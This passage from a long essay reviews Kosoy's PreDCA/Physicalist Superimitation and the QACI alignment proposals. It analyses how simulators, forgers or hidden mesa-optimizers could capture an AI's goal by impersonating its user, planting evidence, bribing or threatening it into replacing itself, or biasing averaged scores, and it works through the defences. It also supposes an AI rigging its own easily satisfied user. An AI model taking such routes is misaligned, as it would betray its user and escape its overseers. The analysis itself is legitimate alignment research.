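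The causal cones also differ from the light cones of physics. Supposing that the AI acts differently means supposing that its program has a different output, and that output changes wherever the program runs. If aliens in another galaxy run the same program on the same inputs, their observations carry full information about the AI's actions, though no signal has reached them, so they are in the AI's future cone. The requirement that a user also affect the AI before time t excludes these aliens, as long as they really are far away.

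Kosoy has since suggested a more elegant definition of cause and effect, which applies the bridge transform twice. The AI first works out which programs run, then treats these facts as a new physical world and works out which programs make a difference to them. The step between the two transforms has two natural versions, and Kosoy said she wasn't sure which is right.

### Does the theory detect programs or information?

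All these tests rely on the bridge transform to identify which programs a universe runs. Soto objected that it doesn't do this. For example, one program might search for a mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, which would prove them consistent, while another searches for a contradiction that follows from the same axioms. If the first succeeds, the second must fail, and an AI that knows basic mathematics will know this.

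Suppose the universe runs only the structure-finder. If the AI imagines that the contradiction-finder had a different result, it must also imagine a different result for the structure-finder, and so a different physical world. By the theory's test, the universe then runs the contradiction-finder too. Soto concluded that the test detects which outputs the universe has information about, a point Kosoy had acknowledged in an earlier conversation. He thought the problem was too deeply rooted in the theory for a small correction and would probably take a theoretical breakthrough to solve.

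Kosoy doesn't think the theory needs to distinguish between programs that are known to do the same thing. If one program is an uploaded human (a human mind running on a computer) and the AI knows that a second program is functionally equivalent, she counts the second as an uploaded human too.

Soto tested this with a more disturbing pair of programs. The first again searches for a structure that satisfies the axioms. The second simulates a person in a room with a computer that gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction. This second program outputs whether the person screamed. The two outputs are linked as before, so a universe that runs only the search might seem to contain a suffering person.

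Kosoy answered that a person produces far more than one bit. A universe that really contains the room also contains information about everything the person does, and the bridge transform detects all of those outputs. The search reveals only whether there would have been a scream. Nobody can extract the person's other outputs by rearranging the program, because the program doesn't contain that information. Soto accepted this.

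The answer works because people are complicated. The original objection still holds for programs with a single bit of output, but this is probably harmless in a search for a human user. PreDCA does not require the user to be biological, however, so a sufficiently complete simulation of Mira counts as Mira. Such a copy doesn't help a forger, because it has the same utility function as the original. To capture the goal, the forger has to make the AI accept a different agent as the user.

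## Can a simulator pass itself off as the user in PreDCA?

A simulator that attacks PreDCA faces an obstacle absent from QACI. Whoever runs a simulation could have decided not to, so the simulator is a precursor in its own hypothesis, where the AI can find it. Kosoy's first defence uses this by having the AI discard, as a probable trap, any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

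Telling the AI that it isn't in a simulation would be simpler, and Soto thought it would be a fine solution, but he said nobody knows how to specify formally which descriptions of a universe count as simulations. Kosoy's filter avoids this problem because it needs only a list of agents and a way to sort them. One commenter on Soto's summary of PreDCA thought every safety proposal has to assume that we aren't in a simulation, since people could do nothing against a hostile simulator. Soto replied that the danger doesn't depend on whether we are in one, since the AI might come to believe that it is and serve simulators who need not exist.

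The filter is also hard to evade by delegating control or redesigning oneself, although Kosoy doesn't go through these cases. If a civilisation hands control of its simulation to a harmless creature and locks itself out, its members are still precursors, because they could have prevented the AI by never starting the project. If they redesign their own minds to resemble ours, their ancestors are still precursors. The AI discards the hypothesis if even one precursor is malign, so the attackers would have to disguise everyone who could have prevented the AI.

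All this assumes that the precursor test works on simulators, but the test has trouble with hypotheses that already imply the AI's creation. Kosoy was less worried about this partly because such hypotheses may be too long to matter, a reason that is least convincing for simulators. A very short description of a Game of Life universe determines everything that happens in it, including its inhabitants' decision to run the simulation. The AI may be unable to predict that decision, which might leave it open enough for the test to work. Otherwise, the filter depends on Kosoy's unfinished repair, in which the AI also examines coarser hypotheses.

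Kosoy hoped the filter would also stop a more direct attack. The AI in her theory can run calculations on an attached computer, and a malign hypothesis might lead it to run a program that takes over the computer. If the AI discards the hypothesis first, it has no reason to run the program.

### Telling simulators from people

The filter depends on the classifier that labels humans benign and other agents either irrelevant or malign. Irrelevant agents are non-humans in the AI's real past, such as animals and earlier AIs, which the AI neither serves nor treats as a warning sign. Kosoy requires only that most malign hypotheses, by weight, contain at least one precursor labeled malign, so the classifier can miss some simulators.

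She suggests building the classifier from the intelligence measure g, the computing resources an agent uses, a very rough model of the human brain, and whatever researchers know about other AIs. In *PreDCA*, an overview of the protocol, Leake (who later proposed QACI) explains how g might help. A superintelligent simulator should have a much higher g than any human, so the AI can reject candidates outside the human range. Leake pairs this with a test of closeness at startup, which favours the person at the AI's keyboard over somebody in the next room. The intelligence test would not exclude simulators who are about as intelligent as human engineers but have bigger computers.

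Catching most of the malign weight may also not be enough. Suppose malign hypotheses start with a million times the weight of the genuine ones and the classifier catches 99.9 percent of that weight. The remainder still outweighs the genuine hypotheses by a thousand to one. The classifier is therefore enough only if the rest of the theory has already removed most of the advantage that simulators get from a shorter bridge rule.

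Kosoy listed the classifier among her main concerns. She had no concrete plan for building it, because it requires knowledge from outside computer science.

Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. Attackers can resemble humans as closely as the details of the AI's search allow, so the model would have to be very precise. It could also describe only how human minds compute, not what they are made of. To require neurons, for example, the designers would have to specify them in whatever terms the AI's own physics uses, which is an unsolved problem. The requirement would also be one more test that something other than a human could learn to pass.

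More broadly, Soto suspected that removing the dangerous hypotheses could be as hard as the original problem of searching through all possible AI programs for a safe one. The AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and its hypotheses determine what it does.

Some attackers would need no disguise, although neither Soto nor Kosoy mentions them. Wei Dai compared a real world with a simulating one and assumed that both obey the same physics. In such a universe, the simulators could be humans, perhaps descendants of people like us. The classifier would correctly label them benign, and Kosoy's first version of PreDCA would then add their wishes to everyone else's. The simulator could also be an AI that humans built and lost control of. The filter has to allow earlier AIs because the real world contains some, so it could detect this one only by an unusual g or unusual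 computing power.

### A simulator with a faster connection

User detection, which looks for the precursor in the shortest loop with the AI, makes PreDCA less reliant on the classifier. When Kosoy introduced it, she thought the AI would probably still have to look for malign agents, since a cleverly arranged hypothesis might make one of them the user. When she later answered Soto's critique, she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. She now hoped for a theorem showing that the AI and its user, who see much the same evidence, end up believing the same hypotheses.

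Soto wasn't sure that this ruled out every way for a simulator to pass as the user, and he described how one could have the shortest loop. In the earlier example, an engineer called Mira reads ten symbols from the AI's screen and types a reply within half a minute. A simulator can perceive the AI's output sooner than Mira does, perhaps just by slowing the simulation down. It can reply by making microscopic changes to the simulated world that depend on what it is doing from moment to moment and affect what the AI perceives. Its loop might close in a thousandth of a simulated second, which would make it the user.

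Kosoy answered that the AI should count every agent whose loop falls within a threshold as a user, rather than only the closest agent, and discard any hypothesis that has several users or none. If a simulator with a very fast connection joins Mira inside the threshold, the hypothesis has two users and the AI discards it. Kosoy granted that this is still a filter, though a less complex one than before. The AI now only has to count the agents within the threshold instead of judging what kind of mind a simulator has.

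Soto then asked whether the simulator could come inside the threshold and push Mira out. Kosoy said it couldn't, because the simulation has to match what the AI would see in the real world, or the evidence will refute it. That includes the AI's exchange with Mira, so the simulation must compute the two responding to each other, and it can't make that loop any looser.

Soto objected that this would hold only if the AI knew every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could tamper with whatever the AI is still unsure about, such as parts of Mira's brain, so that the information takes longer to get through. Kosoy replied that Mira would still be inside the threshold if the information took a little longer.

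Her reply is convincing as far as the visible exchange goes. Suppose the AI displays a random symbol and Mira types it back 20 seconds later. However the simulator rearranges her neurons, the symbol must have taken no more than 20 seconds to reach whatever typed it. But the AI only has evidence about the symbols she types back. If it displays ten symbols carrying 40 bits in total and Mira types back one, it has evidence that 4 bits got through. A hypothesis in which she never took in the other nine fits that evidence equally well, and under that hypothesis she doesn't meet the threshold if it requires nearly all 40 bits. The operators could avoid this by having her copy out everything she reads.

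### A user too crude to count

Kosoy herself then raised the more troubling possibility that the simulation might contain only a coarse-grained version of the user, too crude to register as an agent. The visible loop shows that something reads the symbols and answers them, but a program far simpler than a person could perhaps produce a few lines of typing and a face on a camera.

If the simulator stays out of the loop, a crude Mira doesn't help it, because the hypothesis then has no user and the AI discards it. But if the simulator combines a crude Mira with Soto's fast connection, it becomes the only agent inside the threshold, so the hypothesis has exactly one user and passes. Kosoy and Soto don't describe this combination, but it follows from the rule. In an extreme case, the simulator could read the symbols and compose all of Mira's replies itself.

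Kosoy saw two possible solutions. One is to define coarse-grained agents and count them as candidates for the user. A hypothesis with a crude Mira and a fast simulator would then have two users again, and one with only a crude Mira would have the right user. The other is that a new definition may be unnecessary, because anything that imitates an agent well enough may have to be an agent with similar goals. She thought settling this would probably take more mathematics. The exchange ended with Soto accepting that the threshold fails only if the user is crude.

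*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview, still leaves the question open. She writes that it is unclear whether a low-fidelity user would be enough to fool the AI, since the AI must be unable to tell the simulation from reality. If this is a concern, she again suggests an agent detector that accepts such users.

A simulator could easily fake half a minute of Mira's typing, but it may be unable to fake years of conversation and a brain scan without computing something very like her. But user detection relies on the AI's early history, so a simulator could run a crude Mira at first and fill in the details later, much as a video game draws a room only when the player walks in. The AI would then need some reason to treat the crude early Mira and the detailed later one as the same agent.

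The puppet is a harder test of Kosoy's first way out. The simulator must contain some model of Mira to type what she would type. A detector that accepts crude agents might count this model as a second user and reject the hypothesis, but a detector that sensitive will also find agents in other places.

### When the AI discards the real world

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI is switched on in a room with one user, who can read its terminal. It observes the user through a camera. Kosoy adds in a footnote that the designers would have to set the threshold for agency carefully and make sure the room contains no other agents. Otherwise, she says, they risk the AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist uses his teleporter without noticing an insect inside and comes out merged with it.

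Under the rule about several users, an unnoticed agent would more likely make the AI discard the true hypothesis. Such an agent could be the virus scanner on the AI's computer or a colleague looking over Mira's shoulder. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader.

The threshold for agency therefore has to be low enough to admit a crude Mira but high enough to exclude the virus scanner and any chatbot on the same machine. Kosoy doesn't discuss these requirements together, and they may conflict. If the threshold admits those programs, the real world has too many users. Raising it to exclude them may also exclude the crude Mira, which would leave a simulator as the only user in its hypothesis. No threshold would meet both requirements if a chatbot turned out to be more of an agent than the crudest Mira who can fool the AI.

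An enemy in our own world could exploit the rule by hiding a small agent in Mira's terminal. The agent wouldn't have to impersonate her, because its presence in the loop would give the true hypothesis a second user. At first this might do little harm, because the AI would act on hypotheses in which the agent doesn't exist, and in those it would still serve Mira. If the AI later found the agent, the evidence would rule out those hypotheses too, leaving only contrived ones. Kosoy's outline doesn't specify what the AI should do if no hypotheses remain.

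The older filter for malign precursors can also reject the true hypothesis about the world. Soto's examples of harmless precursors included distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. Kosoy wants the classifier to label all non-human agents in the AI's real past irrelevant, which would include these aliens. Her summary of the filter, however, exempts only humans, animals and earlier AIs, so under that rule the filter would reject the true hypothesis because of aliens who never invaded. A better list of exemptions might not help, because the proposed tests measure an agent's intelligence, its computers and its resemblance to a human. Aliens who could have invaded us may score the same on all of these as aliens who simulate us. The two groups relate differently to the AI's world, but to recognise that difference the classifier would need the formal account of simulation that the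 filter was meant to make unnecessary.

As an invented example, suppose the AI assigns 98 percent probability to a real world with such aliens, 1.9 percent to a real world without them, and 0.1 percent to a simulation whose builders pass as human. If the classifier labels the aliens malign, the AI discards the first hypothesis and rescales the rest, which leaves 95 percent for the world without aliens and 5 percent for the simulation. The simulation's probability has risen 50-fold without any evidence for it. The AI would also plan as though the aliens didn't exist, however strong its evidence that they do.

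*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* drops the malign classifier, which removes this problem but lets in simulators who never try to be the user. Suppose a hypothesis contains a fully detailed Mira and simulators who stay out of her exchange with the AI. This hypothesis has exactly one user, so the AI keeps it. Suppose also that the simulators will make Mira's world wonderful if the AI obeys them. An AI that faithfully serves Mira then has a reason to obey, even though nobody has counterfeited the user. Kosoy hopes that the AI would take such a hypothesis seriously only if Mira, reasoning well from the same evidence, would too.

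### Tampering with the user from inside the world

The AI might also try to supply its own user. It could write a small program whose only goal is a row of zeros, connect the program to the AI's output, and exchange messages with it every microsecond. The program would respond faster than any human could and be easier to satisfy.

Kosoy relies on the precursor test to block this trick. An agent whose existence depends on the AI's behaviour can't be a precursor, which also excludes an agent that the AI persuades someone else to build. The test doesn't exclude an existing person whom the AI might prefer to Mira. But the AI would have to draw that person into the loop before the cutoff, and the test measures the loop as if the AI were acting at random, so drawing them in deliberately shouldn't count.

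*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doesn't list a separate precursor test among the protocol's steps, but the protocol serves only the part of the user's life before the AI began to influence them. An agent that the AI made has no such part, so this restriction may exclude it as a precursor test would. Kosoy doesn't say whether she intends this.

Since the goal depends on the user's past, an adversary could attack the evidence about that past instead of the user. A commenter on Soto's summary pointed out that the AI can't observe the past directly. It has to infer what someone did from what remains, such as a photograph or the things they bought for their house. An adversary could destroy these traces or plant false ones.

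Soto regarded both as very basic attacks that a capable AI should see through, because physical events are so interconnected that erasing or faking evidence leaves traces of its own, and the AI reconstructs the whole past, not just one person's file. The commenter asked whether the traces would be enough and whether anyone could bound that, since blowing up many things at once might destroy more information than the AI could recover from elsewhere. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that the AI needs only a good understanding of a person's preferences and that anyone with a large digital footprint has probably left enough evidence for that.

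Soto also argued that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would be weak in other ways, so people could probably switch it off. Soto thought it would be a strange coincidence if the AI's abilities failed only in the way that altered its goal. This is a fair point about accidents, but an adversary would aim for exactly that failure. Someone who burned Mira's letters and forged her diary would not impair the AI's abilities in physics or engineering. Soto did think it worth asking whether physical limits on reconstructing the past could make PreDCA somewhat more dangerous in a very capable system.

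PreDCA limits what a forged diary can achieve. The AI looks for the program that best explains Mira's behaviour, including what she would do in situations that never arose, and her present habits are evidence about that program. A forger would therefore have to make the diary agree with everything the AI can still learn from Mira herself. The AI has no motive to help the forger, because tampering with the evidence wouldn't change what Mira wanted before the launch and would only make the AI's estimate of it worse.

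## Could a theorem guarantee that the AI finds the right user?

Kosoy would prefer a proof to a filter that screens out malign agents. In 2022 she conjectured that PreDCA might not need to look for such agents, because an AI and a user who observe each other closely should arrive at compatible beliefs. If so, a simulator could deceive the AI only with a hypothesis that the user would also find plausible when reasoning well from the same evidence.

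### From Aumann's theorem to five conditions

The conjecture builds on a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Suppose two people start with the same prior and then learn different things. Aumann proved that if each knows what probability the other now gives to some event, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal. They don't have to exchange their evidence, because each person's probability already reveals something about what that person has seen.

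As Kosoy explained to Filan in 2022, an AI whose hypotheses are about its own observations violates the assumption that it shares a prior with its user. The AI's prior is about camera images, while the user's is about what she sees with her own eyes. Kosoy thinks one result is the malign-prior problem, in which the AI concludes that it is in a simulation but a person with the same evidence does not.

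The disagreement can be very large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it takes 400 bits to specify the location of the AI's camera in the real world, and also 400 bits to specify the location of the eyes of Mira, the engineer from the earlier examples. Simulators who want to influence the AI store its camera feed somewhere that takes only 300 bits to specify. They have no reason to do the same for Mira's view, which still takes 400. If the two worlds are otherwise equally simple, the AI favours the simulation by 2^100 to 1, while Mira considers both equally likely.

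Kosoy listed five conditions under which she expected two agents to agree, however complicated the translation between their points of view. She said little about what each contributes, so the reasons below are partly a reconstruction.

1. The agents inhabit the same physical universe. Claims about which programs it runs then mean the same thing to both of them.
2. Each can see what the other sees. This gives them the same evidence, and anyone who simulates one of them in detail has to simulate the other too.
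3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe. Neither agent's hypotheses then need a bridge rule, so the 100 bits in the example disappear.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors. This loosens Aumann's requirement that the priors be identical.
5. They have similar utility functions. Kosoy wasn't sure that the theorem would need this condition.

### Why a good simulation must contain the user

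The second condition provides most of the protection against simulators. To fool Mira's AI forever, they would have to compute everything she does that the AI could notice by watching her through a camera and talking to her. If the AI can observe her closely enough, they would need a detailed simulation of Mira. Infra-Bayesian physicalism considers which programs a universe runs, not where it runs them, so Mira might be in any universe that runs her program. She therefore has as much reason as the AI to take the simulation hypothesis seriously, even though the simulators only wanted to influence the AI.

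If this is right, every hypothesis the AI ends up believing contains Mira, and her relationship with the AI in that hypothesis identifies her as the user. Kosoy concludes that a hostile agent could survive only inside a hypothesis that Mira should also believe and in which the AI still finds the right person.

The last part doesn't follow from agreement alone. Mira and the AI could both find it plausible that they live in a detailed simulation whose operator reads the AI's output faster than she does. They would agree about the world, but a search for the closest agent would still pick the operator. So PreDCA still needs its rule against hypotheses with several users, even if Kosoy proves the conjecture.

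There is also a gap where Mira knows something that the AI doesn't. Kosoy doesn't discuss this case, but suppose the simulators give their Mira a different childhood and make sure that nothing she does in front of the AI reveals it. The real Mira would reject this hypothesis because she remembers growing up. The AI doesn't have those memories, and the simulated Mira might want somewhat different things. The more the AI learns about Mira's past, the fewer such changes the simulators can hide from it.

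The argument also covers only simulations that could fool the AI indefinitely. Kosoy described a shorter attack to Filan, in which the simulators promise something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a program they designed. When nothing wonderful happens, this refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the original AI no longer exists. Filan mentioned a variation in which the simulators threaten a catastrophe if the AI ever disobeys them. An AI that believes the threat will always obey, so it won't find out that the threat was empty.

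### Could the argument be circular?

Kosoy didn't explain why the agents' utility functions might matter. A likely reason is that an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case its hypothesis allows, and the worst case depends on what the agent wants. Two agents with the same evidence but opposite goals would therefore prepare for different possibilities, and their behaviour might not reveal any shared belief.

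This would be a serious problem for PreDCA, because the AI takes its utility function from whoever it identifies as the user. If it identifies Mira, it has her utility function, so the fifth condition holds and the theorem guarantees that the two will agree. If it identifies a simulator, the condition fails and the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem would then rule out capture only where it hadn't already happened. Kosoy recognized this herself and said it might make the whole argument a useless tautology.

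She hoped for a solution like one theorists have found for cooperation between programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both defect. FairBot is a program that plays this game after reading its opponent's code. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that they cooperate. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. The system can verify that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both FairBots cooperate, so such a proof exists, and the programs find it and cooperate.

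Kosoy called the analogy vague, and it has a gap. FairBots cooperate because they find a proof that the other will cooperate, so a proof can bring about what it proves. PreDCA's AI adopts Mira's goal because it finds Mira in its hypotheses, not because of any proof that the two will agree. A similar solution would need a step where the existence of such a proof changes what the AI believes or wants, and nobody has proposed one.

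### A hostile program in the search procedure

The conjecture concerns what the AI believes once its learning has gone well. But a learning algorithm that searches for successful programs may find one that pursues its own goals, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Kosoy argued that in PreDCA such a program could arise only inside a hypothesis. The AI learns hypotheses and then calculates the best plan for them, and she suspected that a hostile program can't develop during calculation that involves no learning. Many current systems also learn while they plan, so she proposed counting anything learned during planning as part of the hypothesis.

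A commenter pointed out that a hostile program could also develop in the shortcuts an AI uses to decide which hypotheses to examine and how to revise them. An AI that checked every hypothesis by brute force would use a procedure too simple to hide such a program. A realistic AI would need elaborate shortcuts, and the program could exist partly or wholly in them, so examining the hypotheses would not reveal all of it. It could steer the AI towards hypotheses that model the user almost correctly, with small errors that change which actions look best. The commenter thought this was better understood as a failure of alignment than as a lack of ability to model humans accurately, because some error will always remain and a hostile program could determine which one.

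Kosoy rejected the premise because she intends PreDCA only for an AI whose algorithm converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. That convergence would be a mathematical fact, or at least a well-supported conjecture. Researchers already have guarantees of this kind for support vector machines, a standard method of sorting data into classes, and for some algorithms that learn to act in small artificial environments. The commenter had overlooked how much the protocol relies on mathematical guarantees, and accepted her reply.

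Her answer makes finding such an algorithm the hard part. According to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, researchers so far know efficient methods for certain environments with few possible states, and for some richer ones. These methods generally require every action to be reversible, but some real actions, such as stepping off a cliff, can't be undone. The methods usually contain no preference for simple explanations, and the environments are too limited to represent the real world. Many of the guarantees also assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the algorithm considers. Kosoy and her colleagues developed infra-Bayesianism largely because that assumption doesn't hold for a realistic AI.

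Irreversible actions matter here because the simulators' promise has to work only once. An algorithm that would have found the right hypothesis after a million observations doesn't help if the AI replaces itself after a thousand. Convergence also can't eliminate a simulation that matches reality forever, since no observation will count against it. Even a perfect learning algorithm would therefore need the agreement theorem, or something like it, to deal with faithful simulations.

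A hostile program might also attack the computer it runs on. Kosoy had hoped that the malign-agent filter would discard the dangerous hypotheses before the AI acted on them, but a version without the filter needs another defence. She proposed giving the AI carefully chosen initial beliefs about the side effects of running programs, such as the belief that the vast majority won't hack the computer. These beliefs must leave the AI willing to run programs, so that it can learn, but wary enough to avoid one that might escape. Engineers could make this balance easier to find by securing the computer. In her 2023 overview, she adds that randomly varying the exact code might help, presumably because attacks that exploit hardware flaws often depend on the details of the code.

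In a later forum note, Kosoy outlines an AI whose learning part runs computational experiments before it receives any observations of the outside world. She thinks a program that has never seen that world is unlikely to work out how to attack it. She also concedes that an AI cannot, in general, learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because some mistakes are irreversible. Her AI would instead learn facts about mathematics and use them to plan under whatever beliefs about physics its designers had supplied. The guarantee would no longer cover errors in those beliefs, so choosing them well would matter more.

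### What the comparison with cryptography supports

Soto doubted that any training procedure could provide such a guarantee. He had come to accept that one might prove theorems about a learning algorithm, but he still thought simulators had too many ways to trick an AI for any human-designed procedure to remove them all.

Kosoy replied that a large variety of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. Cryptographers also face a vast space of possible attacks, but they have protocols that are immune to all of them if the assumptions hold and certain widely believed conjectures about which computations are hard are true. Soto agreed.

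She is right on the logical point. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is intractable. The proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, so no one has to list every possible attack. An agreement theorem would similarly show that any hypothesis good enough to convince the AI must also convince the user.

But cryptographers have advantages that Kosoy lacks. Before they prove anything, they define what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, while PreDCA still has no complete definition of the user an attacker would impersonate. Cryptographers also usually limit the attacker's computing power and give the legitimate parties a secret key. Simulators in another universe may have any amount of computing power and can read every secret in the world they simulate. A proof for PreDCA would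 have to rely on the symmetry between the AI and its user, and cryptography gives no evidence that this symmetry is strong enough.

Soto's doubt is still reasonable as a doubt about feasibility. Kosoy believes that deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, has theoretical guarantees that nobody has yet discovered. In her view, researchers must either find these guarantees and modify the method until it has the ones they want, or invent a completely different algorithm. She expects either to be hard but is cautiously optimistic, partly because researchers can search for an algorithm more easily when they know exactly which mathematical property it must have. She also warns that a proof protects a system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions, much as a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone whose password is their birthday.

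### What changed in Physicalist Superimitation

In 2023 Kosoy revised the protocol and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, after the idea of an AI that receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively. The new version still locates the user by the short causal loop with the AI and discards any hypothesis with several users or none. It drops the explicit filter for malign agents, so it depends more heavily on agreement.

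In the overview, Kosoy calls her claim the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. She expects two physicalist agents in the same universe to end up with similar posteriors (their beliefs after taking the evidence into account) if they start with similar priors and see mostly the same evidence. The condition about utility functions is gone, and she doesn't explain whether she found a way around it or simply left it out. She adds in a footnote that the theory has no real rule for updating beliefs, so posteriors aren't well defined in general. She means agreement in some behavioural sense that she hasn't made precise, so the conjecture can't yet be proved or refuted.

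The overview does clarify what the theorem is for. Kosoy proposes to call an AI aligned when it does what is best according to the user's own utility function and beliefs. The definition uses the user's beliefs, even though an AI could have more accurate ones, because someone choosing an AI can judge it only by what they currently believe. An AI that starts from those beliefs and gathers more evidence will still improve on them. Under this definition, Mira has no grounds for complaint if the AI acts on a simulation hypothesis that she ought to believe herself.

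Requiring similar priors is more demanding than it sounds. Kosoy compares the difference between a person's prior and the AI's to the difference between two programming languages for describing worlds. In a setting where the AI can recover from every mistake, evidence eventually makes the difference unimportant. She admits that the real world isn't such a setting, but thinks this may not be critical. But the simulators in Xu's argument benefit from this difference. Suppose the AI's language describes their universe in 40 fewer bits than Mira's language does, while both languages describe a rival hypothesis in the same number of bits. Relative to that rival, the AI then gives the simulators' hypothesis about a trillion times as much weight as Mira does. Kosoy suggests that the protocol might have to make more use of the prior it infers for the user.

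People also may not be physicalist agents at all. Kosoy notes that humanity took a long time to accept that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and that people remain confused about free will and quantum physics in ways that a physicalist agent shouldn't be. If people do give their own viewpoint a special place, the third condition fails. She therefore considers an AI that gives a special place to the user's viewpoint instead of its own. The AI and the user would still agree, but bridge rules would return, and simulators could again gain an advantage by putting the user's view somewhere easy to describe. Kosoy doesn't count this as a failure of alignment, since the user would find the same simulation hypothesis compelling. But the simulators would still gain influence over what the AI does, without having to impersonate anyone.

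### Has anyone proved it?

The most important later change concerns the monotonicity principle, under which a physicalist agent could never want a program not to run. Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the theory, and it was one reason to doubt that humans are physicalist agents. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren presents Kosoy's solution, a new version of the bridge transform that lets an agent conclude that a program isn't running. Roughly, the new version assumes a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must.

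Suppose a hypothesis allows every possible combination of physical events and computational results. Under the old transform, this implies that any set of programs might be running, but under the new one it implies that none are. This is because the new transform handles complete ignorance about the connection between physics and computation the same way as knowledge that there is no connection. Making a hypothesis more specific can therefore introduce possibilities that the vaguer one excluded. This could affect the search for a user, because Kosoy's proposed repair to the precursor test relies on vaguer versions of a hypothesis. Ogren doesn't discuss how the new transform would affect that repair.

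With monotonicity gone, Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap. Regret is roughly how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Researchers still have to define it for physicalist agents and then prove that it stays small. Kosoy's answer about hostile programs in the search procedure depends on such guarantees. She also points out that even under the new definitions, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits what anyone could prove.

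To serve Mira, the AI must infer her utility function from her policy. The overview contains a related conjecture that, for a certain kind of ideal agent, the policy determines an essentially unique utility function. Kosoy later added a note that this conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. This doesn't refute the agreement conjecture, but it is a reason for caution about informal claims that nobody has yet stated precisely in mathematics.

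No proof of an agreement theorem for physicalist agents seems to have appeared, and no published work from 2026 seems to take the conjecture further. In 2023, Kosoy planned to develop the general theory of agents first and to treat Physicalist Superimitation as at best a second priority until that theory was much more advanced. She described the protocol as an informal model, the first of three stages, to be followed by a rigorous but unrealistic toy model. She has since proposed renaming it Computational Superimitation. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, calls it one candidate approach. The two papers she announced in April and June 2025 are about the general theory of learning.

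## What happens when genuine and counterfeit locations both survive?

Without a proof like the one Kosoy hopes for, a search may accept both the real user and an impostor. QACI adds up the results from every place where it finds the question, and PreDCA infers a user's goal from each hypothesis that passes its tests. The AI ends up with a weighted collection of goals, some of which an adversary may have supplied. The rule for combining these goals determines how much a minority of counterfeits can influence the AI.

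### Averaging the scores

Leake and Persson call QACI's rule Compose and leave its definition open. Their simplest suggestion is a weighted average of the scoring functions. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the average with an enormous score.

Leake hopes that averaging will drown out accidental mislocations, and a hypothetical example shows why it might. Suppose these mislocations hold 0.3 of the weight, divided equally among a thousand unrelated scoring functions whose scores are spread at random between 0 and 1. Together they add about 0.15 to the combined score of every action, but they typically change the difference between any two actions' scores by only about 0.004.

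Forgers can make all their scoring functions favour the same action. Suppose counterfeit locations hold 0.3 of the weight and score action B at 1 and action A at 0. The genuine locations hold the other 0.7 and score A at 0.55 and B at 0.45. The combined scores are

A: 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.385

B: 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.615

B wins, although 70 percent of the weight belongs to people who prefer A. These numbers are also invented, but a general condition follows from the same sum. Write p for the counterfeits' share of the weight and d for the genuine gap, which is A's genuine score minus B's. The counterfeits put B ahead by p, and the genuine locations put A ahead by (1 − p) × d. So B wins when

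p > (1 − p) × d.

Counterfeits need just over 9 percent of the weight if the gap is 0.1, and about 1 percent if it is 0.01. They need more than half only if the genuine locations score A at 1 and B at 0.

The condition also limits the damage. Counterfeits with 30 percent of the weight can't get an action chosen if the genuine locations score it more than 0.43 below their top-scoring action. With 1 percent of the weight, the limit is about 0.01. QACI's users could therefore protect themselves fairly well by scoring every disastrous action near 0 and at least one good action near 1.

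If an action is a command that builds a better AI, a sabotaged version could look almost the same as a sound one, and honest users who can't tell them apart will give them similar scores. Disagreement among honest users also narrows the gap between two actions' average scores. If half the genuine weight scores action A at 1 and action B at 0, and the other half does the reverse, the gap is zero, and any counterfeit weight that favors one action decides which is chosen.

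Forgers with different aims are weaker. If ten of them each hold 0.03 of the weight and back a different action, none can overcome a genuine gap of 0.1, which is worth 0.07 after weighting. They could still win by agreeing on one action that suits them all.

These shares also depend on Leake and Persson's rescaling, which keeps a located question from losing influence when its answer is hard to find. Suppose the genuine question has 7 units of weight and a forged one has 3. Finding the answers divides the genuine question's weight by a million but the forged question's by only a thousand, because the forger has made the forged answer easy to find. The forged question would hold 99.8 percent of the combined weight without rescaling, but holds 30 percent with it. However, rescaling also means that a forger whose question the search accepts doesn't have to make the answer easy to find. Rescaling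 also doesn't remove an answer planted at the genuine location. If that answer has 30 percent of the weight of all the answers found there, it keeps 30 percent of the location's influence.

### Bargaining with forgers

Leake's first response in the dialogue is to hope that the users inside QACI will work out a decision theory that lets them stop worrying about forgers.

One worry is that a forger could blackmail the users with a function that gives a top score to something they would dread, unless they make concessions in their own function. The users can do unlimited mathematics through QACI, so they could discover the threat and might give in. Leake and Persson therefore suggest replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining method that they hope would make such threats harder. They mark this choice as a "maybe" in their formula.

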